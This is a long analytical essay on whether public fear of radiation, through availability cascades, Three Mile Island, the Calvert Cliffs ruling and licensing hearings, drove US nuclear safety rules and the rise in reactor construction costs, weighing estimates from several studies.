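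*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a narrower process, the availability cascade, in which belief that a danger is serious reinforces itself as people mention the danger more often and more vividly. It draws on the availability heuristic, which is people's frequent habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In a town with a chemical dump, for example, one resident who knows nothing about the dump hears the neighbours worrying and sensibly concludes that there is something to worry about. Another has doubts but keeps quiet to avoid the neighbours' disapproval. Both make it look as though everyone agrees, which helps to persuade the next person.

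Some people, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, try to start cascades on purpose. Environmental groups have drawn attention to Three Mile Island to win tighter regulation, and companies have publicised huge damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. These campaigns can do good by forcing people to discuss a neglected problem. They can also spread a mistaken belief so widely that it leads to wasteful laws, so Kuran and Sunstein want civil servants to be better protected from sudden public demands.

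### What happened at Three Mile Island

Estimates of the average dose from the Three Mile Island accident to the roughly two million people nearby range from about 1 millirem, in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, to about 2 millirem, in Nordhaus's essay for the Breakthrough Institute. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give 1.7 millirem, about what people in the area receive from natural sources in five or six days. They put the highest off-site dose at about 83 millirem, which is less than a year of natural radiation.

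Long-term studies have mostly found no detectable effect on health. A study of 32,100 people who lived within five miles of the plant found no significant difference in their overall rate of cancer deaths, according to the Health Physics Society's *Society News Archive* (2002). But *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities* notes that the expected increase in cancer at the estimated doses was less than 0.05%, or under one extra case for every 2,000 that would have occurred anyway, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. The evidence that any health effects were small therefore comes mainly from the dose estimates, and the health studies are evidence only that those estimates were not badly wrong.

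By January 1980, the Nobel laureate Rosalyn Yalow had similarly complained that researchers were wasting time and money looking for physical effects that the doses were too low to cause, and that the search would cause more distress.

Some research fits less well with the official account. The epidemiologist Steven Wing argued in 1997 that people downwind had higher cancer rates, although critics said smoking might have contributed to the lung cancers. WHYY's *The Three Mile Island accident and the enduring questions* describes a Penn State team's 2017 report that one type of thyroid cancer was common among people who had been near the plant. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* considers it uncertain whether the accident caused the extra thyroid cancers. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* accepts that gamma-ray doses were low, but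 argues against simply dismissing the hundreds of residents who described symptoms such as hair loss and vomiting. These findings leave some doubt about local effects, but the radiation could have caused a large increase in cancer only if the estimates of the dose, or of the harm per unit of dose, were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

People heard a much more frightening story at the time. Press reports conflicted over whether the NRC had ordered an evacuation. The NRC later explained that journalists were relying on many sources while knowledge of the accident was changing quickly, and it conceded that residents had too little information to decide for themselves whether to leave. There were also reports that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the top off the reactor. The newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers about "the worst nuclear power plant accident of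 the Atomic Age" and warned that it could get much worse. On Sunday 1 April, four days after the accident began, experts established that the bubble could not explode, because the vessel contained no oxygen.

About 144,000 people living within 24 kilometres of Three Mile Island left home for about a week after the accident, according to *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that its main health effect was mental distress, which the commission thought was short-lived. Some later research suggests that the distress lasted for some people. *Social and Mental Health Impact of Nuclear Disaster in Survivors* summarises a study done about 17 months after the accident. It compared 38 local residents with people who lived near an undamaged nuclear plant, near a coal plant or near no plant. The Three Mile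 Island residents showed more signs of stress than any other group, both in what they reported and in their hormone levels. The study was small, but it suggests that fear measurably harmed residents even though radiation apparently did not.

Politicians changed their positions too. In March 1979 President Carter was calling for faster licensing of nuclear plants, and by April he wanted to use nuclear power only "as a last resort". Carter had worked on naval reactors, and he visited the site on 1 April. Poberejsky and Gex repeat an anecdote in which Carter told his staff that the accident was minor but would not say so publicly because he worried about opponents of nuclear power in his own party. If the story is true, it clearly illustrates the social pressure Kuran and Sunstein describe.

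The change in public opinion is harder to attribute to the accident. The polls CNAS cites are more than ten years apart, and in that time construction costs also rose sharply and campaigners became better organised.

The accident's effects reached well beyond Pennsylvania. New safety rules followed, and American utilities cancelled 32 reactors partway through construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues point out that shutting down and starting up are the riskiest parts of running a reactor, so some of these precautions may have increased the danger. They also suspect that the accident made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

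### How much these theories explain

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued that the psychometric studies looked more successful than they were because they averaged people's ratings. When he examined individual ratings, the standard dimensions explained only about 20 to 25% of the variation in perceived risk. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's averaged data, dread and unknown risk explained 60%.

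Averaging can produce a gap like this because it cancels out personal differences. If the qualities of a hazard explained 20% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest was unrelated from one person to the next, they would explain about 95% of the variation in averages taken over 75 people. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that averages hide detail and probably make people's judgements look more consistent than they are. Averages may still be the right measure for explaining why a whole society treats nuclear power differently from cars. They are much less useful for predicting who will turn up to oppose a plant, since mild worry among many people and terror among a few can produce the same average.

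Another objection is that the public judges risk sensibly and experts leave things out. Technical assessments usually multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. On that measure, one certain death equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths. Someone could reasonably think the second is worse, because a disaster on that scale can destroy a whole community. People may also object more strongly to a danger that others impose on them, especially if someone else gets the benefit. Americans also had some reason to doubt official reassurance, since the AEC had spent two decades promoting the reactors it regulated.

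These are good reasons to give some hazards extra weight, but they do not determine how much, and they also apply to the alternatives. If lack of consent counts against reactors, it should also count against the fossil fuels that replaced them, because people downwind of a coal plant have not agreed to breathe its smoke. The risk of catastrophe is a stronger reason to treat nuclear power differently, although it matters less if a very large release of radioactivity is extremely unlikely.

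Kasperson and colleagues reject any division between "true" risk and risk that society has distorted. They think public alarm can correct technical assessments that ignore indirect harms, such as lost trust in institutions. Their framework therefore cannot show by itself that a reaction was excessive. Showing that requires a separate estimate of the harm the reaction prevented, including any harm the technical assessments left out.

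The framework is also hard to prove wrong, because with so many stations and so much feedback, almost any outcome will fit after the event. One can explain an outcry over an accident by saying that the stations amplified the risk, and indifference by saying that they weakened it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this in 1988, calling their framework "fledgling" and saying that only time would tell whether a full theory could predict how the public would respond to new risks.

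Researchers can test parts of social amplification in experiments. In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills gave people balanced information about a high-dread or low-dread topic and had them pass it along a chain, each writing a message for the next person. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially for the high-dread topic. People who knew more about the subject were less affected. Showing participants the original information again did not remove the bias. The study supports the idea that retelling can amplify a risk even when nobody is trying to cause alarm, but it does not show that the effect is large enough to change laws or investment.

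The evidence on whether the Three Mile Island accident reduced reactor construction is mixed. Poberejsky and Gex compared the United States with a weighted combination of other countries, chosen to resemble it before the accident, and estimated that it could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident. This probably overstates the accident's effect, because American orders had nearly stopped before 1979. Csereklyei, however, found that the accident had no worldwide effect on construction, even though news of it spread around the world. Public alarm seems to have crossed borders more easily than its effects on construction did, so the consequences of a scare probably depend a great deal on a country's institutions and the state of its industry.

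## Whether public fear produced the nuclear safety rules

The second claim in the nuclear warning is that public fear produced the safety rules. Fear had some effect, and in at least one case regulators tightened a standard partly to reassure people. But the AEC's advisers were worrying about meltdowns in 1966, years before meltdowns became front-page news. Opponents of new reactors first outnumbered supporters in polls after Three Mile Island, when many of the rules already existed. In the early 1970s opponents were a minority, but they were gaining new ways to challenge plants in court and at licensing hearings.

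### Protests before 1971

Fallout from nuclear weapons tests made radiation a political issue in the 1950s. Two committees of radiation experts, one American and one international, responded to public concern and new research by lowering the dose limits they recommended. The AEC adopted the lower figures as its 1961 limits. According to the NRC's official history, the committees stressed that they had no evidence the old limits were dangerous.

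The first big protests against reactors came soon afterwards. Residents fought the plant at Bodega Bay and another at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City. Both utilities dropped their plans after AEC staff indicated that approval was unlikely. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes how new networks of activists grew out of these campaigns. The "triangle" was the alliance between the utilities, the AEC and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. One leading activist in California condemned this alliance as rule by a small elite.

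By the late 1960s, a major complaint about nuclear plants was the hot water they discharged. They release more waste heat into rivers and lakes than coal plants do, and the heat can harm fish. The AEC answered that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. Utilities started adding cooling towers and ponds anyway, because they found lawsuits, delays and bad publicity harder to bear than the expense. Opponents could therefore change a plant's design without a new safety rule, over an issue that had little to do with fear of radiation.

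Fear had a more direct effect on the limits for radioactive releases. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that 17,000 more Americans would get cancer each year if everyone received the permitted dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation experts thought this greatly exaggerated the risk, partly because the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed targets that would cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100. According to the official history, the agency wanted to add protection, reassure the public and make its critics less persuasive. The industry would have to change less than the factor of 100 suggests, because in 1968 most plants had already kept their releases of radioactive gases below 1% of the limit.

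### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970 and required every federal agency to consider the environmental impact of its actions. The AEC interpreted this duty narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment at a licensing hearing only if someone raised the subject. Its regulatory staff already had more applications than they could handle, and the AEC feared that full reviews would cause long delays.

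Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). On 23 July 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The judges wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and had to examine environmental questions itself. The AEC chose not to appeal. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, wanted to repair its reputation with environmentalists. Nordhaus's essay for the Breakthrough Institute wrongly calls the ruling a Supreme Court decision.

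Licensing stopped for about 18 months while the AEC rewrote its procedures. Benson found that the wait for a construction permit averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications under review at the time, and 33 months for applications filed later. The ruling must explain some of this increase, since the AEC now had to review plants that were already running or half built as well as new ones.

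The ruling cannot explain all of the increase in waits. Benson points out that waits were already getting longer in the late 1960s, when applications were arriving much faster than the AEC could hire staff. Dividing the groups this way also exaggerates the contrast. Of two applications filed in January 1970, one that took 12 months would fall into the first group and one that took 30 months into the second, even if the ruling had affected neither. Waits for operating licences also kept growing through the 1970s, which suggests that something besides the new environmental paperwork was slowing the agency down.

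The Calvert Cliffs ruling also changed safety rules less than Nordhaus suggests. He lists operator training, control-room indicators and emergency planning among the requirements that followed it, but in its history the NRC describes very similar requirements as responses to Three Mile Island. The case was mainly about who had to assess a plant's effects on the environment. Fear of radiation may have motivated some of the people who sued, but the law they sued under applied to the whole federal government.

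### Engineers' doubts about emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before it melts. Experts had trusted the containment building around a small reactor to hold the radioactivity even if this system failed. Larger reactors produced more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In 1966, the AEC set up a task force on the problem because its advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to. The task force reported in 1967 that a meltdown was improbable but could breach the containment, so protecting the public now depended on the emergency cooling.

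In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long (a real core is twelve feet long). They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. About 90% of the emergency coolant flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not settle whether the emergency systems would work. But the result surprised the researchers and raised doubts about the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident.

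The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them from Congress, partly because it feared they would help people contesting licences. In June 1971 it issued interim requirements, which forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the requirements as vague. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of these doubts.

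The AEC began public hearings in early 1972 to settle the matter. They took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Three states, the four main reactor manufacturers, several utilities and an alliance of 60 campaign groups took part. Some of the AEC's own experts criticised its position, and activists accused the AEC of intimidating staff who disagreed. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim requirements. The AEC also applied the rule to reactors that already had licences, which it rarely did with a major new requirement.

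Public fear explains the publicity around the rule better than the rule itself. The AEC wrote the interim requirements because its own tests had gone badly, although it hurried to finish them to avoid a public argument. The technical doubts also continued after the hearings. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted a technical review which found that no computer program could adequately describe how coolant would flow in an accident. The same review reported that many reactor designers considered the new rule excessively conservative. Engineers could agree that the uncertainty was real and still disagree about how much protection it justified.

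The hearings badly damaged the AEC. Critics had long complained that one agency could not both promote and police reactors, and *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, a law review article, treats such criticism as the motive for abolishing the AEC. But the industry had complaints about the AEC too. When President Nixon asked Congress for a new energy agency after the Arab oil embargo, one purpose was to license reactors faster. Yet when Congress split the AEC in 1974, it gave the safety work to the NRC, which had no duty to get reactors built. In 1977 Congress also abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members had been allies of the AEC.

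### Rules that followed accidents

Two accidents led to rules that are hard to blame on exaggerated fear. In March 1975, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC then required plants to install better fire protection.

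Three Mile Island exposed more faults. Regulators had assumed that the likeliest cause of a serious loss of coolant was a break in a large pipe. What actually happened was that a valve stuck open, the instruments gave a confusing picture, and the operators turned the emergency cooling down to a trickle. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. After the accident the NRC:

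- set tougher standards for training, testing and licensing operators
- promoted the use of simulators and a review of control rooms
- stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every site
- opened an office to study reports from working plants
- studied how small failures could become large ones
- required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant

Most of these measures correspond to something that went wrong. The accident also frightened people, and Congress pressed the NRC to improve emergency planning, so fear and evidence both favored new rules. But a regulator under less pressure might have added fewer requirements. Nordhaus counts hundreds of new ones and accepts that some of them probably improved safety.

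The effect of public fear is easier to see in the NRC's attempt to remove a rule. In June 1990 it proposed allowing regulatory exemptions for materials that would expose nobody to more than 1 millirem a year, a hundredth of the annual limit it was then adopting for members of the public. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC eventually shelved the plan. Fear may therefore do more to keep old rules in place than to create new ones, which would help explain the regulatory ratchet. The NRC's current proposal to delete ALARA suggests that the ratchet can reverse when the politics change.

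### What the licensing records show

People often measure the growth of regulation by counting regulatory guides, in which the agency's staff explain how to meet its rules. The usual figures are 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The NRC's list supports the 1971 figure, since it dates guide 1.21 to December 1971 and guide 1.22 to February 1972.

This sevenfold increase overstates how much the rules grew. The AEC issued its first guide only in November 1970, so the count started near zero. The guides are not binding, and many of the early ones may have explained requirements that had existed for years. Still, Benson found that the staff published as many as 36 new guides in 1973 and revised 30 in 1978. A utility that spent most of the decade building one plant had to keep up with all of them.

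In *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), Linda Cohen examined whether opponents caused the delays. She sorted the objections they raised at hearings on construction permit applications from 1966 onwards and recorded the outcome of each. By Benson's count of her results, licensing boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections (Cohen's own subtotals add up to 87). Only four won a major concession. In one case a group submitted 223 issues, and the board allowed about a dozen.

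Cohen then estimated how much longer a permit took when opponents raised each kind of objection, allowing for the year of the application:

| Type of objection | Extra months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and emergency cooling | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Environmental review | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Radiation in normal operation | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Technical environmental questions | −2.2 | 2.9 |
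| Procedure | −3.7 | 2.9 |

Procedural objections added no measurable delay, although well-funded opponents raised them in 94% of their cases. This suggests that opponents did not cause delay just by turning up and using legal tactics. Objections about accidents added almost a year, even though the boards ruled in all 18 cases that the issue was too general to decide for a single plant. The boards could have refused to discuss it. Cohen concluded that they allowed the discussion because the regulators themselves were unsure that reactors were safe, and that these doubts caused most of the delay.

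This is good evidence against the idea that opponents won by obstruction, but weaker evidence about fear. Opponents may have brought up accident risks mainly at plants with real problems, which would have taken longer anyway. Public attention may also have made officials more cautious, and Cohen accepts that staff probably prepared their cases more carefully when opponents were present. She also notes that opponents had more influence on general rules than on individual plants, as in Calvert Cliffs and the cooling hearings.

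Her figures also show a lot of delay that objections don't explain. Without objections, an application filed in 1966 would have taken about 15 months, and one filed in 1970 would have taken about 29. The AEC had a backlog and new environmental reviews to carry out, and poor administration caused some of the delay. Assembling a licensing board for Forked River in New Jersey took 26 months, even though nobody contested the application.

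Other evidence complicates Cohen's view of the regulators. *Need for Additional Improvements*, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that almost 97% of NRC reviewers thought plant designs were either adequate or overly cautious. The agency does not seem to have been full of doubt, but its reviewers may have been satisfied because they had already demanded changes. By 1978 no application for a construction permit had ever been approved without them. An MIT study, *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices upon light water* (1978), blames the industry for the constant changes, arguing that the way it had chosen to bring reactors to market made them inevitable.

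Benson measured a different kind of opposition by counting the documents that state governments filed in licensing cases. Among reactors whose applications began in the same year, a one-standard-deviation increase in a state's filings (on a roughly logarithmic scale) was associated with a 9% longer wait for an operating licence. For applications filed from 1975 onwards, the same increase was associated with a wait about 31% longer. More liberal states filed many more documents than other states after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, but not before it.

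Benson states that the design does not identify causes. The wait could have produced the filings, since a state has more time to send documents when a review drags on. Comparing reactors from the same year also removes anything that slowed every plant at once, including a nationwide rise in fear. The 9% is therefore a poor measure of how much public opinion mattered overall. (Benson also found that plants with longer reviews later reported fewer safety incidents.)

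Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, went further than Cohen at a *U.S. Senate Hearing on "Three Mile Island"* in 2009. He said that contested hearings had not delayed plants, because they took place before or during construction, and that by March 1979 the United States had issued more licences than the next five countries combined. His second point is a useful reminder that regulators usually granted licences. His first is too strong, since a hearing before construction can delay the start of construction. Cohen cites an official estimate that each month of permit delay cost $3.6 million. At that rate, an 11.2-month delay would cost about $40 million, even if the opponents lost on every point.

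### Did veto points matter more than fear?

A veto point is a place in the legal or political process where an opponent can delay or stop a project. Benson cites a 1995 comparison of Japan and the United States by Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth, who argued that the many veto points in the American constitution made it easy to fight nuclear policy at every level of government. On this view, the number of veto points matters more than how frightened people are.

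A simple example shows why the number of veto points could matter so much. Suppose opponents have an independent 5% chance of stopping a plant at each veto point. The plant has a 95% chance of surviving one veto point and about a 60% chance of surviving ten. If greater fear doubles the opponents' chance to 10%, the plant's chance of survival falls to 90% with one veto point, but to about 35% with ten. Fear and veto points amplify each other's effects, so there is no general answer to which matters more.

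American history fits this picture fairly well. Waits for permits grew rapidly while most people still supported nuclear power, and some veto points caused delays without much public fear. The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania waited 51 months for its permit, mainly because a river commission had to approve its water supply. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, stood idle for more than half a year because federal agencies disagreed. A Cato Institute article quotes the NRC as calling that episode "fragmented and uncoordinated" decision-making.

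The ten-mile evacuation rule unintentionally gave states a way to block nuclear plants, because the NRC could not force them to help with the plans. New York refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts refused over Seabrook, just across the state line. In 1988 the NRC decided to accept plans written by the utilities themselves, assuming that states would help in a real emergency. Seabrook got its licence in 1990. Shoreham never operated commercially because its owner settled with New York, which had much more power over a company based there than Massachusetts had over a plant in another state.

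France is the best-known foreign comparison. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced the Messmer plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear reactors. It did so without a public or parliamentary debate. Large protests followed, but AI Impacts notes that they achieved much less than protests elsewhere. Reactors came to supply about 70% of French electricity. The state owned both the electricity system and the nuclear industry, so opponents had few opportunities to intervene.

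The comparison supports the veto-point explanation without proving it. France had little oil of its own, which gave politicians a stronger reason to persist, and we can't tell from the size of its protests whether the French were as afraid as Americans. Germany and Italy also show that fear can stop reactors without a long series of hearings and lawsuits, when the government or the voters decide directly. After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government decided to close Germany's remaining plants by 2022. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011, with 94% opposed the second time.

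Governments can also remove opportunities to block a project. In 1972, when Congress feared power shortages, it let the AEC issue temporary operating licences for about a year without full environmental reviews. The NRC later combined the construction and operating licences into one, but the Vogtle reactors, which were built under the combined licence, still ran late and over budget. Giving opponents fewer chances to intervene was therefore not enough to make a reactor cheap.

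## How much of the cost increase came from safety rules

Adjusted for inflation, American reactors started in the mid-1970s cost more than four times as much as those started eight years earlier. Almost everyone who has studied the increase thinks safety rules caused some of it, but published estimates of their share range from less than a third to nearly all. The effect of the rules is hard to isolate because they raise costs mostly by adding engineers, slowing work and lengthening construction, and bad management can do all three.

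### Where the money went

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Including financing, the cost in 1982 dollars rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest plants to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. About three quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land per kilowatt. The rest came from financing, longer construction and rising prices for those inputs.

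The government's statisticians could not work out how much of the cost increase was due to regulation, because they had no direct measure of regulation. They tried substitutes, such as a weighted count of the rules. Construction time was one of the best predictors of overnight cost, but they warned that it reflected design changes, backfits and poor productivity all at once.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines how the cost of one design, a standard Westinghouse plant, changed between 1976 and 1987. It uses a Department of Energy database that splits the plant's cost into 61 accounts, each for a component or a service needed to install it, and calculates each account's share of the total change. The increase was spread across many accounts, but indirect costs made up 72% of it. The main ones were engineering work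 at head offices, supervision on site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

The last edition of the database, from 1988, listed possible reasons why these costs had grown: the spread of safety rules and codes, designers' reactions to them, repeated rework, demands for extreme precision, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. Most of these trace back to regulation in some way, but the database did not quantify any of them.

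Workers also got much less done per hour. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the volume of steel or concrete installed per hour of labour fell by about 14% across American construction over the period they studied. At nuclear sites it fell five to six times faster, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island.

IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study which found that workers building nuclear plants lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Changing rules are an obvious cause of the rework. They could also have caused some of the waiting, since a late design change can delay deliveries, but a missing tool is usually a management problem.

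### Dividing an increase between two causes

Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied the steel and concrete containment building in detail. Its cost depends on how much of each material the design needs, what the material costs, what workers earn and how much they install in an hour. When several of these change together, their effects multiply, so it is not obvious how much of the increase each one caused.

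Suppose a job costs $100, all of it wages. If the hours needed double and the hourly wage rises by half, the cost triples to $300. Counting the extra hours first attributes $100 of the increase to the hours and $100 to the higher wage. Counting the higher wage first attributes only $50 to the wage and $150 to the hours.

The logarithmic-mean method gives an answer that does not depend on the order. It divides the total increase by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new and old costs, then multiplies the result by the logarithm of each factor's own ratio:

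- The total increase is 200, and 200 ÷ ln 3 is about 182.
- Hours account for 182 × ln 2, or about $126.
- Wages account for 182 × ln 1.5, or about $74.

By this method, the main cause of the containment building's rising cost differs by period. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, and costs rose mainly because workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. Between 1987 and 2017 Westinghouse introduced a new reactor, the AP1000, which relies on natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency. That cooling requires a gap between the steel and the concrete, so each layer has to support itself, and the steel shell became five times as thick. The thicker shell was by far the largest cause of the increase in those years.

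This arithmetic shows which quantities changed, but not why. To find the reasons, Eash-Gates and colleagues used patents, journal papers and their knowledge of construction to match each change with the activities that probably caused it. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to research and development, and about another 30% to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that no rule directly required.

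### What the 72% and the 30% mean

People who blame regulation often cite these two percentages, but both are easy to misread. The 72% is the share of the increase that came from indirect costs. These include payroll taxes and supervisors' wages, whether a supervisor spends the day preparing for an inspection or looking for a missing delivery. Rules would account for 72% of the increase if they caused all of the indirect part and none of the rest, but nothing in the data shows that either is true.

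The 30% applies only to the direct costs of the containment building, which were 3 to 4% of the cost of a whole plant. But IFP applies it to whole plants, saying that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in their costs between 1976 and 1988.

The effect of the rules on whole plants could well be larger than 30%. The containment figure leaves out indirect costs, which rose most. It also counts the thicker steel shell as research and development, although the new cooling system was partly a safety measure. The rules may also have indirectly caused some of the decline in workers' performance, for example if constant changes lowered morale.

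The 30% figure may also be too high. The containment is a plant's largest structure subject to nuclear safety standards, so inspectors probably interfere more there than in an office block on the same site. The figure also depends on judgement. Eash-Gates and colleagues linked the fall in productivity before 1987 to three activities because all three were happening at the time, and had no separate measurement of each.

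The dates are a bigger problem for using these figures to explain why construction stopped. About 80% of the increase in containment costs came after 1987, nearly a decade after the last order of the boom. The 72% figure covers a period that begins in 1976, when orders had already collapsed.

### Evidence for a large effect

Older studies cover the more important years, and several attribute most of the increase to the rules. The Department of Energy (1981) estimated that real costs rose about 10% a year at first and about 7% a year later, mainly because of added safety and environmental rules. An index of construction prices rose only 2% a year more than general inflation, so higher prices for labour and materials cannot explain most of the increase.

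The best-known statistical estimate comes from a 1980 paper by Soon Paik and William Schriver, but later writers disagree about what it found. Kemp and Van Doren (2022), in *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change*, report that it found regulation raised costs by nearly 70% between 1967 and 1974. IFP, apparently describing the same paper, puts the increase at 176%.

Kemp and Van Doren also report that Robin Cantor and James Hewlett found that growing and unstable regulation raised costs by 10 to 25% a year. Over seven years, 10% a year would roughly double the cost of a plant, and 25% would multiply it by almost five. The higher rate is faster than total costs rose in the Energy Information Administration's data, so it could be right only if something else, such as growing experience, was making plants cheaper at the same time.

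Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst who considered nuclear power too costly, described how the rules raised costs in his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, which IFP quotes at length. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, restrain pipes, separate backup equipment, install more instruments and keep far more documentation. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, components got in each other's way thousands of times. Each time, the crew had to work elsewhere while someone recorded the conflict, referred it to an engineer and waited days or weeks for an approved drawing.

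Komanoff cited an estimate by the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, that changes during the 1970s doubled the labour, materials and equipment needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work. The industry had an interest in blaming regulators, but Komanoff, a critic of nuclear power, had much less reason to accept the figure. Other evidence suggests that labour grew more than materials. Oak Ridge, a federal laboratory, estimated in 1980 that the quantities of most materials had grown by only 25 to 50%.

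The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that changing regulations had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. The total real increase in the Energy Information Administration's data was a factor of about 4.4, so if he was right, all other causes together raised costs by only about 10 percent.

### Plants caught by Three Mile Island

Rules introduced during construction should raise costs more than rules that builders know about from the start. The main evidence is *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), the source of Nordhaus's figure that plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. The later plants also took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures are overnight costs, which exclude interest,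 so interest does not explain the difference. Lovering and colleagues took the increase as a sign that licensing, regulatory delays and backfits were adding to the work.

The difference is large, but the new rules after the accident probably caused only part of it. Slow projects were more likely to fall into the later group, whatever had slowed them down, and the comparison of permit waits before and after the Calvert Cliffs ruling has the same flaw. Delays from any cause also raise a project's overnight cost, because it has to keep paying supervisors and engineers.

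St. Lucie 2 in Florida, finished after the accident, did much better. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the same research, reports that the plant took just six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Its builders had the same national regulator as everyone else, so a plant could still be built quickly and fairly cheaply under the new rules, though other utilities might not have been able to match it.

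Estimates for new plants are much lower than 2.8 times. IFP reports that the changes required after Three Mile Island added about 10% to a new plant's labour costs and 15% to its materials costs. If that is roughly right, the timing of the rules mattered far more than their content, because tearing out a finished pipe and designing a replacement can cost many times more than installing the right pipe first.

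Costs had also been rising well before the accident. According to Kemp and Van Doren's summary of the data, overnight costs rose 190% across the 48 reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. Nordhaus estimates in a Breakthrough Institute essay that reactors finished after the rule changes that followed the Calvert Cliffs decision cost about 25% more than earlier ones. That is a small part of a 190% increase, so if rules caused most of the early rise, gradual rule changes must have contributed as well as sudden ones.

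### Size, management and the price of money

Utilities bought larger reactors because they expected a lower cost per kilowatt. The Energy Information Administration found that larger reactors did cost less per kilowatt when construction time was the same. But larger plants took longer to build, and the extra time added more to the cost than the larger size saved. Meeting safety rules for larger reactors may have taken some of that extra time, but the industry chose to build them that large.

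The same analysis found that utilities that managed construction themselves had lower overnight costs than those that hired someone else. Their costs also fell with experience, which suggests that some of the increase was avoidable under the existing rules. However, more capable utilities may have been more likely to manage their own projects.

Coal plants offer another way to check how much of the increase was specific to reactors. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, states that the real cost of nuclear plants due in the 1980s was more than five times that of plants finished in 1971. The cost of coal plants roughly tripled. If coal plants' costs rose only for reasons common to all power plants, causes specific to reactors raised nuclear costs by a factor of about 1.7, or about a third of the increase by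 the logarithmic method.

That comparison is crude because coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules, and the result depends on the years chosen. A Harvard and MIT team found that nuclear costs rose two to three times faster than coal costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). On those figures, half to two thirds of the increase in nuclear costs was specific to reactors. That share would include the effect of increasingly complex designs as well as the rules.

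American utilities also built many different reactor designs. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar-Rangel found in 2015 that standardisation lowered costs in both France and the United States, while new designs raised them. They argue, in Pielke's summary, that companies learn much more from building the same design again than from experience elsewhere in the industry.

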